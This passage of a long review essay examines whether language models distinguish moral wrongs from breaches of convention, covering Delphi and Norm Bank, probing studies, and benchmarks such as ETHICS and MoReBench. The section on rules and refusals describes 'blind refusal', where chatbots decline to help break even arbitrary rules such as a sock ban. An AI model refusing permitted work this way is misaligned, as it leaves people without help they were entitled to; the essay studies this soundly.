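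Varying two kinds of value independently is a better way to detect confusion between them. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about good and bad deeds and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small model whose parameters anyone can download. It rated the grammar of an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. Bad grammar did not affect the model's ratings of morality.

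Most of the open models that Cho and colleagues tested confused morality with grammar, but the closed ones did not. Some closed models, including GPT-5.4 nano, did fail when asked about the price of an object in the background of a good or bad deed. Grammar is largely a matter of convention, so these results make it more plausible that moral disapproval could also affect a model's judgements about manners. They don't show that it does, because people don't normally blame each other for grammatical mistakes.

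### What a direct test would need

A direct test could combine Turiel's questions with the method that Cho and colleagues used. The acts should be new, so that the model can't have met the standard answers. Suppose that guests on an imaginary island must leave a blue stone by the door. One guest brings no stone, and another pushes an old man down the steps. The experimenter describes each act once in the language of manners and once in the language of serious wrongdoing, then asks whether it would still be wrong if the host had allowed it:

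| Act | Description | Answer if the model draws the distinction | Answer if it follows the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing no stone | "a little rude" | fine | fine |
| Bringing no stone | "a terrible wrong" | fine | still wrong |
| Pushing the old man | "a little rude" | still wrong | fine |
| Pushing the old man | "a terrible wrong" | still wrong | still wrong |

Only the middle two rows are informative. Nearly all ordinary examples resemble the first and last rows, because people usually describe bad manners as rude and violence as wrong.

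For each act, the effect of permission is the fall in the probability of a "wrong" verdict:

$$\Delta = p(\text{wrong} \mid \text{forbidden}) - p(\text{wrong} \mid \text{allowed})$$

A model that draws the distinction should have a much larger $\Delta$ for conventions than for harms. But this comparison requires acts that start out about equally bad, as Fitton and Dowker's results with children suggest. Suppose a model has a single scale of disapproval, and permission divides the odds of "wrong" by seven for every act. A breach of convention that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.56, while an assault that starts at 0.99 falls only to 0.93. The $\Delta$ values of 0.34 and 0.06 look like a moral/conventional distinction, even though permission reduces the odds by the same factor for both acts.

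The test would also need people to answer the same questions, because models should be compared with people's answers rather than with a perfect score. In Kelly's survey, permission changed many people's verdicts on spanking, so a model whose verdicts on harmful acts never changed with permission would be less like people than one whose verdicts sometimes did.

A model could pass all these tests without caring about stones or old men, as Levy thought an inmate could. That hardly matters for the dispute about Delphi, because what a caregiver robot needs is to respond differently to a custom that has been waived and an assault that has been permitted. A model that passed the tests on new acts with misleading descriptions would have shown that it can do this.

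### Verdicts that shift with the question

The experimenter would have to ask each question in several ways. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2,939 quarrels from "Am I the Asshole", then changed how the stories were told. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as flipped when the identical question was repeated (4–13%). Retelling the quarrel from another point of view, without the forum's jargon, flipped 24.3%.

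The form of the question mattered even more. The researchers varied, for instance, where the instructions appeared and whether a model gave its verdict before or after its explanation. Answers to different structured versions of the question agreed only 67.6% of the time. All four models are well over a year old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

Irrelevant context can also change a model's moral verdicts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short, unrelated story, such as one about a foul smell, before questions about 500 situations from Norm Bank. The stories shifted the probability of a given verdict by an average of 6 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model and the story's tone. The largest shifts were in Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, which became much more likely to answer "wrong" after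 unpleasant stories.

These results don't show that models fail to draw the distinction, since people's verdicts are unstable too. But if a change of narrator can flip a quarter of verdicts, one flip after the host gives permission is very little evidence that a model draws the distinction. A test has to show that permission affects verdicts more than changes that shouldn't matter do, and that it affects them more for conventions than for harms.

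The distractor experiment could also provide evidence about the distinction if researchers sorted the situations by Social Chemistry's category labels and compared the shifts in verdicts. If a foul smell made verdicts on assaults and dress-code violations harsher by similar amounts, that would fit a single scale of disapproval. It would not prove one, since bad moods might affect two separate kinds of judgement equally.

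Instability is also a reason to distrust high scores on tests of moral reasoning. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models score much worse on a test based on Kohlberg's stages when the prompt or language changes. It attributes this to the models matching the form of a good answer instead of reasoning from principles. Turiel's questions have an equally recognisable form, which is another reason to disguise them.

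### Rules and refusals

Chatbots sometimes refuse to help people break rules. Researchers call it "blind refusal" when a model refuses whether or not the rule deserves to be obeyed. A model that won't help an employee get round an office ban on blue socks, for example, may seem to have mistaken a silly convention for a moral duty.

The refusal alone can't establish this. The model may classify the ban as arbitrary and still refuse, because its developers trained it to be cautious about helping with rule-breaking. Asking for its verdict on the socks separately would show whether the problem lies in its judgement or in its policy about when to help. (For the employee, the result is the same.)

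In Turiel's scheme, breaking a convention is wrong, though not very seriously, while the rule is in force. The informative cases are therefore those in which the rule changes but the harm doesn't. A model that draws the distinction should help with the socks once the manager has lifted the ban, but should still refuse to help humiliate a trainee even if the manager has allowed it. A model that judged only by the rules would help with both. One that still refused to help with the socks would be treating a convention as a moral rule, as Blair's psychopaths did.

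### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also look for the distinction in a model's internal activity, which avoids some of the problems with its answers. As a language model processes a text, it represents it at each layer as a long list of numbers, $h$. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes this list as input. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

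$$w \cdot h + b > 0$$

Researchers choose the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ so that, for example, sentences about morality score above zero and neutral sentences score below. If the probe also separates new sentences, the model's activity contains information about the difference. But the model might not use that information, and the probe may have picked up a correlated feature, such as the presence of violent words.

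The results depend largely on what researchers compare morality with. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), an early study of right and wrong in such models, describes normativity as behaviour that conforms to society's expected norms. That definition covers both manners and morals, so no result could separate them.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on small open models, one for each moral foundation. Each probe's weights define a direction, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. The moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore represented the foundations as distinct but related.

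It is less clear whether the common element is morality. Each probe learned to tell moral sentences from neutral ones from only 64 examples, though it had 2,049 parameters. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the common element might reflect emotional content in general. If so, an outraged sentence about a guest's table manners might also score highly.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used breaches of social norms as their control, citing Turiel as the reason. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, they calculated a direction from the difference in average activity between two sets of scenarios, then applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven models not yet trained as assistants, each of the five foundations was separable from social norms, though weakly in places.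 To meet the minimum standard, a moral example had to outscore a social-norm one more than 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Authority was the moral foundation that stood out most clearly from social norms. This fits poorly with the idea that the models have rediscovered Turiel's distinction, because he would treat many rules about respect for authority as conventional. The directions may partly reflect topics, since posts about police officers and bosses differ from posts about queues and clothes in many ways unrelated to morality.

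### The same machinery for theft and bad manners

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, with one phrase better than the other. The moral pairs concern harm, fairness and the like, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Other pairs concern prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the annotators largely agreed.

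Fourteen open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters then completed sentences such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". Liga and colleagues wanted to know which attention heads, the components that carry information between words, were responsible for the verdict. They ran the model on the worse phrase but copied in one head's output from the better phrase, and measured how far the verdict improved. In each model they had already used other moral pairs to pick out ten heads that seemed to specialise in morality. The new pairs showed that these heads did no such thing:

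| | Sentence ends "is morally" | Sentence ends "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads' share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other kinds of norm | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Preference for the better version lost without these heads, moral pairs | 23% | 18% |
| The same, other kinds of norm | 28% | 21% |

The models used the same heads to judge cruelty, rudeness and carelessness. Removing these heads also reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by more than a third in 400 scenarios from ETHICS.

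The same models could also tell the standards apart, which counts against reading this result as the single scale of disapproval that critics of pooled labels fear. When completing the phrase "is a matter of" after five worked examples, they gave the highest probability to the annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They typically confused morality with prudence or etiquette with taste, rather than morality with etiquette. As with Sackris's argument about the brain, general-purpose machinery doesn't rule out a distinction between kinds of verdict.

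The models' internal activity reflected more than the topic of a scenario. Liga and colleagues also wrote "twins" with almost identical wording, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. The first is mainly a moral matter and the second a prudential one. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity for the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time. But the information about the standard affected verdicts only slightly. In seven of the eight models tested, removing it reduced the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%.

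In another part of the study, the researchers examined features, which are patterns of activity that an automatic method extracts from a model. Some features that had seemed to detect moral content were responding largely to the word "morally". They responded almost as strongly to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as to real moral examples, and without the word they barely responded, even to cruelty. A researcher who had compared only moral sentences containing "morally" with neutral sentences lacking it would have mistaken these features for detectors of moral content.

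Filtering for annotator agreement removed the pairs in which two standards seemed equally relevant, and those are the ones that people argue about. The experiments also didn't test whether a model would still judge an act wrong if it were permitted or done in another country. A model may classify greeting the host as a matter of manners but object just as strongly to skipping the greeting when the host says not to bother. The results do show that even small models can hold the information that Delphi's label leaves out.

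None of these studies measures what happens to that information when a model trains on pooled verdicts. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary training as an assistant weakened the separation between moral foundations and social norms for all five foundations in one Qwen model, and strengthened it for care in one Llama model. Researchers could make a similar comparison for Delphi by training one copy of a model on Norm Bank's three-way label and another on the same acts with Social Chemistry's categories restored, then giving both copies and the original the questions about permission. If the first copy did as well as the original, pooling would have done little to reduce the model's ability to tell the two kinds of wrong apart.

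## What scores on moral benchmarks measure

Delphi's designers tested it more simply, by checking its verdicts on Norm Bank examples it had not seen in training. Jiang and colleagues report that these verdicts matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time. The off-the-shelf language models of the time scored between 60.2% (GPT-3) and 79.5% (GPT-4). In their 2022 preprint, Jiang and colleagues took GPT-3's score as a sign that such models lack moral sense and need "moral textbooks".

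That conclusion depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A maths exam of long word problems has poor construct validity if pupils fail it because they read slowly. Researchers can check construct validity by comparing the results with those of another test of the same ability. If both tests measure that ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other.

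A language model's answers on one moral test may not predict its answers on another. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two questionnaires based on moral foundations theory. One asks how far people endorse abstract values, and the other asks them to judge concrete acts. In people, answers to one explain 17% to 38% of the variation in answers to the other. In the two models, the figure was 1% to 10%. Each model answered consistently within each questionnaire, so a researcher who used only one would have seen a stable moral outlook that the other did not confirm.

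### How Delphi scored 92.8%

The 92.8% is the share of 1,000 free-text verdicts that the Delphi team's human raters found plausible, by a majority vote of three.

Plausibility is a lenient standard. A rater who would call it wrong to mow the lawn with a stolen mower could still accept "it's rude" as plausible, because stealing from a neighbour is also rude. The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, as did the people who supplied Norm Bank's judgements, so the score mainly shows that Delphi's verdicts are acceptable to the kind of people whose judgements it was trained on.

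The team also scored Delphi automatically, on a test set of 98,627 examples. Its accuracy on the exact three-way label was about 80%. Jiang and colleagues then merged "discretionary" with "positive", as they did when testing Delphi-Hybrid, and counted only whether Delphi put an act in the correct one of the two resulting classes. For the free text, they sorted about 1,000 verdict phrases into positive and negative. "It's rude", "it's dangerous" and "it's wrong" all express disapproval, so under this scheme a model that called a murder rude would be marked correct.

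This scoring is suitable for testing whether Delphi can predict approval and disapproval, which it evidently can. But the comparison with other models is less informative than it looks. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when the prompt included up to 30 worked examples, which put it ahead of GPT-4 without examples. Thirty examples can show a model what sort of answer the researchers want, but they can hardly teach it morality. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000, compared with 93.2% after training on all of them. Models that already contained a good deal of information about the world therefore needed few examples to do well on most of the test.

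Small changes in wording can also change what a test measures. Delphi's developers gave it 8,094 statements about human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it disagreed with only 0.2%. Disagreeing with the first version may mean only that some people lack the right in practice, so most of the apparent bias could have been a description of existing conditions.

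### A perfect score without the distinction

Suppose that a test contains 1,000 acts: 400 moral wrongs, 300 breaches of manners and 300 harmless acts. Crowdworkers disapprove of the first 700 and have no objection to the rest. Four imaginary models take the test, and a program checks only whether each verdict is on the correct side:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
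| 400 moral wrongs | "it's bad" | "it's wrong" | "it's rude" | "it's wrong" |
| 300 breaches of manners | "it's bad" | "it's rude" | "it's wrong" | "it's okay" |
| 300 harmless acts | "it's okay" | "it's okay" | "it's okay" | "it's okay" |
| Score | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

Models A, B and C all get a perfect score, although Model A detects only disapproval, Model B distinguishes moral rules from conventions, and Model C mistakes each for the other.

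Human raters would probably catch Model C, since few people would find "it's rude" a plausible verdict on a murder. They would not catch Model A, because "it's bad" is plausible for all 700 acts.

Model D classifies every moral wrong as wrong but does not classify breaches of manners as wrong. It scores 30 points lower than Model A, even though only Model D's verdicts distinguish the moral wrongs. GPT-4 may have lost some points to Delphi for the same reason. The published scores don't show whether it did, because Jiang and colleagues divide them by type of question rather than type of norm.

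Before Model A gives its verdict, the probability that a randomly chosen act is a moral wrong is 400/1,000, or 40%. If Model A calls the act bad, the probability rises to

$$\frac{400}{400+300}\approx 57\%$$

The verdict has ruled out the harmless acts and done nothing else.

Reporting separate scores for morals and manners would not solve the problem, because Model A would get 100% on both. The test needs a question whose correct answer differs between the two, such as whether the act would still be wrong if the people in charge allowed it. In this simplified example, the answer is yes for the 400 moral wrongs and no for the 300 breaches of manners. Model A has no basis for treating them differently. If it answered yes every time, it would score 100% on the moral wrongs and 0% on the breaches of manners. With the two groups weighted equally, that averages 50%, the same as guessing.

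### Better than people at ETHICS

ETHICS, which supplied about 1% of Norm Bank, is also widely used as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Its five parts, which include justice and commonsense morality, are limited to unambiguous situations so that there is a widely shared answer to predict. The items were also filtered to make it harder for a model to find the answer from telltale words. The benchmark has a regular test set and a harder one.

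Choosing unambiguous situations removes most moral controversies, but it would not remove questions of manners, because people can agree about those too. Almost everyone agrees, for example, that wearing pyjamas to a funeral is inappropriate.

In 2022 Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman reported that a language model could outscore people on the ETHICS benchmark. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) stress that the same study also found that the models made basic moral errors that people rarely make, and that rewording a scenario could reverse a verdict even when its moral content stayed the same.

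A model can score higher than people and still make worse mistakes, because accuracy counts errors without weighing them. If a person misses eight items out of 100, all close calls, and a model misses five, including one where it approves of leaving a baby in a hot car, the model gets the better score despite making a much more serious mistake. As with SCRUPLES, a person also loses a mark for every unusual opinion, so beating people on such a test means predicting the usual answer more often than a typical individual gives it.

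Kilov and colleagues compare this with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would be poor at maths, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying a number always makes it bigger. The comparison works less well for manners. A system that perfectly predicted what Parisians think about kissing a friend on the cheek would know the custom, because a custom is little more than what people do and expect. Agreement with the public is therefore a better test of knowledge about conventions than about morality, and much of a score that pools the two could come from knowing conventions.

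### When nobody points out what matters

Most researchers have tested models in much the same way as Delphi's designers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with some "ground truth", such as crowdworkers' or experts' answers. Fewer than half (33) asked models to justify their verdicts, and none examined whether the justifications had actually led to the verdicts.

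The reviewers' main complaint is that whoever writes the test cases has already picked out the relevant facts, so a model only has to react to them. Someone writing a short moral scenario leaves out incidental details such as the weather, uses loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and often ends with a choice between two options. The reviewers counted only one paper out of 69 that gave models unfiltered information and left them to find the moral issue. The short phrases that Delphi judges are an extreme case, since "driving your friend to the airport with a car you stole" contains almost nothing but the relevant facts.

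Kilov and colleagues gave twelve published scenarios to six models and 22 lay people. For each scenario, respondents listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. The researchers picked the best lay answer to each scenario, and 590 other people then compared pairs of answers without any correct answer to go by. No model did significantly worse than the lay answers on any of the five tasks, and several did better.

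The second experiment used twelve new scenarios, written without loaded language and with irrelevant details mixed in. It also added answers by professional philosophers. This time several models did worse than the lay people at finding the relevant features.

The statistical model behind these comparisons gives each system a skill score, $\beta$, relative to the lay answers. The probability that an assessor prefers the system's answer to the lay one is

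$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

Converting the published scores for the first task, finding the relevant features, gives these probabilities:

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
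| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Claude fell the most, from 53% to 41%. But the models' advantage in the first experiment was small, and in the second experiment no model differed significantly from the lay people on two of the other tasks, giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

The experiments also can't show why the results changed. The new scenarios differed from the old ones in their wording and irrelevant details, and they could not have been in the models' training data. The new assessors were mostly British, while the original ones were mostly North American. Any of these differences might explain part of the fall. All six models are old by now, so the results are better evidence about the tests than about what current models can do.

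The construct validity of the assessors' judgements is also uncertain. The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any task. This may be because they have no more moral skill, or because untrained assessors don't recognise the extra skill they have. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may also have responded to style. In the published version, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) add that an average of 72% of assessors in the first experiment agreed on which answer was better. With about twelve assessors per comparison, guessing alone would produce about 61% agreement.

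### Marking the reasoning

If moral dilemmas have several defensible answers, a test could score how a model reasons instead of which answer it gives. *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with 1,000 scenarios, some in which a person wants advice on an everyday dilemma and others in which an AI system has to make a decision by itself. For each scenario, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and a second expert reviewed them, for a total of 23,018 criteria.

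The criteria fall into five groups, which cover whether the model identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, weighs the considerations, gives helpful guidance and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things a good answer should avoid. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets. Suppose a scenario had only four criteria, weighted 3, 2, 2 and −3. An answer that met the first two, missed the third and avoided the mistake in the fourth would earn 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 of 10 points, or 80%.

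Chiu and colleagues mainly marked the models' written-out thinking. On average, the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 48% of those on weighing considerations. The two figures are hard to compare because a model can often avoid harmful advice by saying nothing on the subject, but can only get credit for weighing two considerations if it writes about both. The gap may therefore not mean that the models behave better than they reason.

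How much a model writes generally affects its score. In several model families, a smaller model outscored the largest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that large models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so there is less to mark. When they corrected the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families they compared. The uncorrected score therefore seems to measure both the quality of a model's reasoning and how much of it the model writes down.

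The scores were almost unrelated to the models' results in mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, an article for Scale AI, take this as evidence that moral reasoning is a distinct ability. A test of moral reasoning should measure more than mathematical skill, but a test that mostly measured wordiness could also be unrelated to mathematics. The result would be more convincing if the scores also matched those from another good test of moral reasoning.

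In the most useful check, experts wrote answers of about 500 words to 30 of the scenarios, some deliberately poor and some as good as they could make them. The good answers averaged only 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Good answers from other experts, who argued for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. The similar averages suggest that the criteria don't favour one side of a dilemma. Since both averages were low, a model can score far below 1 and still reason as well as an expert writing about 500 words.

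### A more optimistic reading

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* makes models look worse than they are. (Lazar also co-wrote *Discerning What Matters* and *Beyond Verdicts*, so the optimistic and sceptical sides share an author.) They point out that the philosophers listed everything a good answer might mention, while the models had to write one answer, and nobody puts every relevant consideration into a single answer.

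Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write lists of criteria too, and checked how much of the philosophers' lists they covered. The results on 100 scenarios, published in June 2026, also include the most recent scores for ordinary answers:

| Model | Ordinary answer | Model's own list of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
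| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |

The higher scores in the last column show that models can name more considerations than they include in an ordinary answer. But Mistral 7B, a small and old model, did better on this measure than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge. It is at least as likely that the measure is too easy, since a long list of sensible generalities will cover much of what any philosopher writes. Scores for ordinary answers do separate the large models from the small ones, by at least 9.8 points.

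In a second comparison, considerations found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by 2.26 to 1. Zhu and Lazar made this comparison harder for the models by using the scenarios in which the philosophers seemed to have most to add. As they acknowledge, more considerations don't necessarily make for better reasoning. They also used GPT-5.4 to help decide which considerations were unique, and it had the highest ratio of the eleven models, at 4.44.

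Third, they found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were less general than *MoReBench*'s own rules require, and that rewriting those criteria raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. If the original criteria required a particular wording or a minor detail, this is a fair correction. But general criteria are easier to meet, and Chiu and colleagues had asked for criteria specific to each dilemma, so some of the increase may come from making the test easier.

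The reply rebuts the claim that low scores show a lack of moral knowledge. It is less convincing about how well models weigh considerations, because a list can include both honesty and kindness without showing which matters more.

### Do any of these tests separate morals from manners?

A model can earn full marks on Delphi's test and ETHICS just by predicting approval and disapproval. The other two benchmarks give credit for reasons, so they could in principle reward a model for giving the right kind.

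One of the published scenarios Kilov and colleagues used came from Moral Stories, which also supplied part of Norm Bank. Joan is on a first date with Mitch when her ex-boyfriend, whom she still loves, texts to suggest meeting up. The question is whether she should ignore the text and enjoy her evening. She might ignore it because reading messages at the table is rude, because going back to the ex would be bad for her, or because Mitch deserves honesty. Assessors had to choose the answer that best identified the "morally salient features". An assessor who thinks manners are part of morality would credit an answer for mentioning the phone, while one who doesn't might mark it down. The researchers didn't tell assessors which view to take, so the result can't show whether a model separates the three reasons.

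*MoReBench* has a similar case, in which a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the guest wonders whether to eat it anyway. An expert could write a criterion that rewards answers that distinguish hurting the friend from breaking a rule about how guests behave. But none of the five groups of criteria is about that distinction, so a model gets credit for it only if the expert thought to include it. A model that treated every rule of politeness as a moral duty might lose a few points in this scenario and none in most others.

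Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers and sorted the tests by their scenarios, the behaviour they examine and their scoring, but they also don't report whether any test separates moral reasons from conventional ones. They use "ethics" and "morality" interchangeably for what one ought to do, where failing to do it could justify guilt or blame. This definition excludes most matters of taste but not all breaches of convention, since someone who wears pyjamas to a funeral can also expect some blame.

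The MoralExceptQA benchmark comes closer to testing the moral/conventional distinction. MINT Lab describes it as a test of whether models can identify when a rule should be broken, and reports that early models relied heavily on particular words instead of the rule's purpose. Identifying a rule's purpose would help a model explain why a host can waive a dress code but not a ban on hitting guests. But people can have good reasons to break either kind of rule, so recognising an exception doesn't show whether the rule is moral or conventional.

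Delphi's designers also had part of a suitable test. They wrote 259 situations that add context to a simple act, and found that Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's. When they also counted how far the verdicts moved, agreement was 74.5%. Their published examples include wearing pyjamas to a party and wearing pyjamas to a pyjama party, where the second context in effect permits the act. If they had added harmful acts that someone had permitted, this would have been close to a test of the moral/conventional distinction.

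## Whether majority opinion can serve as a moral standard

A model can predict the public's verdicts perfectly and still give bad moral guidance, because the public can be wrong. This would be true even if designers removed every judgement about manners, health and taste from the training data, so that the model learned only what most people consider morally wrong.

### Reporting opinions and giving verdicts

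The Delphi team holds that the system predicts opinion and has no moral authority. Jiang and colleagues release Norm Bank "without necessarily endorsing the correctness" of its judgements. On this view, Delphi's outputs are descriptive predictions of what people judge to be right, not normative claims about what is right.

Talat and colleagues reply that a system that issues moral verdicts is normative whatever its makers intend, because calling an act wrong implies that people ought not to do it. They add that researchers with a new way to measure moral opinion would normally compare its results with those of surveys, ethnographies and behavioural experiments. Delphi's designers instead wrote of a "moral textbook" for machines, which a tool for measuring opinion would not need.

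The claim that verdicts are always normative is too strong if taken literally. An anthropologist who writes "it is wrong to whistle at night" in a list of a village's rules isn't telling readers to stop whistling. Readers can tell from the list whose rule it is, but Delphi's answers don't include that information. Given the statement that we should not pay women and men equally, Delphi outputs "No, we should". The designers could easily have worded the output as a description, such as "most US crowdworkers would disagree".

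Better wording doesn't help when a game-playing agent uses Delphi to rule out actions, because no person reads the prediction and the agent follows it as a rule. Whether Delphi is normative therefore depends mostly on how people use it, and its designers list uses like the game-playing agent among its benefits. Disclaimers may not help much either. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, warn that ordinary users may grant moral authority to a system named after an oracle, despite the terms and conditions they must accept.

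Allen and Karlan also describe Delphi's answers as a statistical amalgam of opinions about similarly worded situations. An early version of Delphi rated it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. Presumably few people would agree, so Delphi's answers may not even reflect majority opinion.

The designers did not treat opinion as the final standard. In their human rights test, they counted every disagreement as bias, including Delphi's disagreement with about 6% of the statements about socioeconomic groups, such as poor and homeless people. If the only aim were to predict opinion, accurately predicting a prejudice would be a success. The designers were right to call it a failure, but that requires a standard that majority opinion can fall short of.

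### What averaging removes

A famous example of the wisdom of crowds is a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to the true weight. Let $w$ be the weight, $b$ an error that everyone shares and $e_i$ the individual error of person $i$. The average of $n$ guesses is

$$w + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

If the individual errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the last term shrinks towards zero as more people guess. The shared error $b$ stays the same however many people take part.

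Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox, which has a single correct value that anyone can check with scales. Some philosophers would object that moral questions have correct answers too. Even if they do, averaging would not remove a prejudice that most people share, and adding annotators from the same population would only measure that prejudice more precisely. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe.

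Opinions also change. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief everyone holds in one age can seem absurd in the next, and mention slavery and homophobia. In their view, societies revise their ethics through debate and dissent, but a model that reduces existing opinions to a verdict gives nobody a chance to take part, which they call "populism without democracy".

The Delphi team revised the model by paying workers to correct its answers to visitors' queries. Repeating this would help a model keep up with public opinion. But correcting labels does not require workers to give reasons or respond to anyone else's, as a debate would. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a bad verdict. The crowdworkers have no control over how a model uses their judgements, and its verdict may be one that no single person holds.

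These objections are much weaker when applied to conventions. If most mourners in a town accept jeans at funerals, jeans are acceptable there, but a landlord's refusal to let to Roma tenants doesn't become right because most of the neighbours approve. A designer who wants to defer to the majority on dress but not on discrimination has to know which judgements are conventional and which are moral, and pooled labels don't include this information.

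Talat and colleagues would prefer designers to build in safety directly, as car makers do with seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics. This is good advice where the dangers are known in advance, but it helps less with a caregiver robot, which would meet many situations its designers had not thought of.

### The procedure Rawls described

Jiang and colleagues appeal to the moral philosopher John Rawls for support. They say that he envisaged showing many people a variety of moral scenarios and looking for patterns in their answers, and that crowd-sourcing made this possible on a large scale.

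Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, starts from people's judgements, but he is selective about both the people and the judgements. He also has a different aim, which is to find principles that can justify decisions when people's interests conflict.

The people must be what Rawls calls competent moral judges. They need normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world and of the case, and a willingness to consider reasons on both sides and to allow for their own biases. They must also be able to imagine each person's interests as their own. Rawls does not define competence by the judges' opinions, because it would then be circular to use their judgements to support principles. He also rejects any definition by race or class. Many crowdworkers would probably qualify, but a phrase such as "ignoring a phone call" gives even a competent judge very little information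 about the case.

Rawls then sets seven conditions for a "considered judgement". Crowd work meets some of them better than others:

| Condition | Do Norm Bank's judgements meet it? |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for the verdict | Mostly |
| The judge does not stand to gain from it | Mostly, since workers have no stake in a stranger's quarrel |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an everyday one | Partly: many situations come from Reddit posts, but workers invented those in Moral Stories |
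| The judge has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair hearing | No: a Reddit post gives one side, and a short phrase gives almost no facts |
| The judge feels certain | Unknown: Social Chemistry asked how many people would agree, not how sure the worker was |
| Competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases, at different times | Usually unknown, because one worker rated most acts |
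| The judge does not reach the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles | Probably |

Rawls's condition on agreement excludes judgements about an act if competent judges are divided over it, because he thinks it unreasonable to be confident in either side. Under a majority vote, the larger side of a six-to-four split would still supply the gold label.

Rawls's condition on conflicts of interest bears on the dispute about non-moral judgements. Drinking soy milk with an allergy affects only the drinker, so Rawls would leave it out. He might include funeral dress, since he counts any want or liking as an interest, and the family's wishes may conflict with a guest's. Still, Rawls, whom the designers cite as their model, asked for narrower data than their "inclusive approach" provides.

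The next step is to find what Rawls calls an explication, a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them carefully to the same verdicts as the judges. The principles must be in ordinary language and as few as possible. Delphi reproduces verdicts, but it stores what it has learned in 11 billion parameters, which nobody can read, discuss or reject as principles. Rawls also distinguishes explication sharply from a psychological or sociological study of moral judgements, and Delphi is better described as such a study.

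Finally, the principles have to pass four tests:

1. They match the considered judgements of competent judges. Rawls expects individual quirks to cancel out, as in the ox contest.
2. Competent judges come to accept them after free criticism and open discussion.
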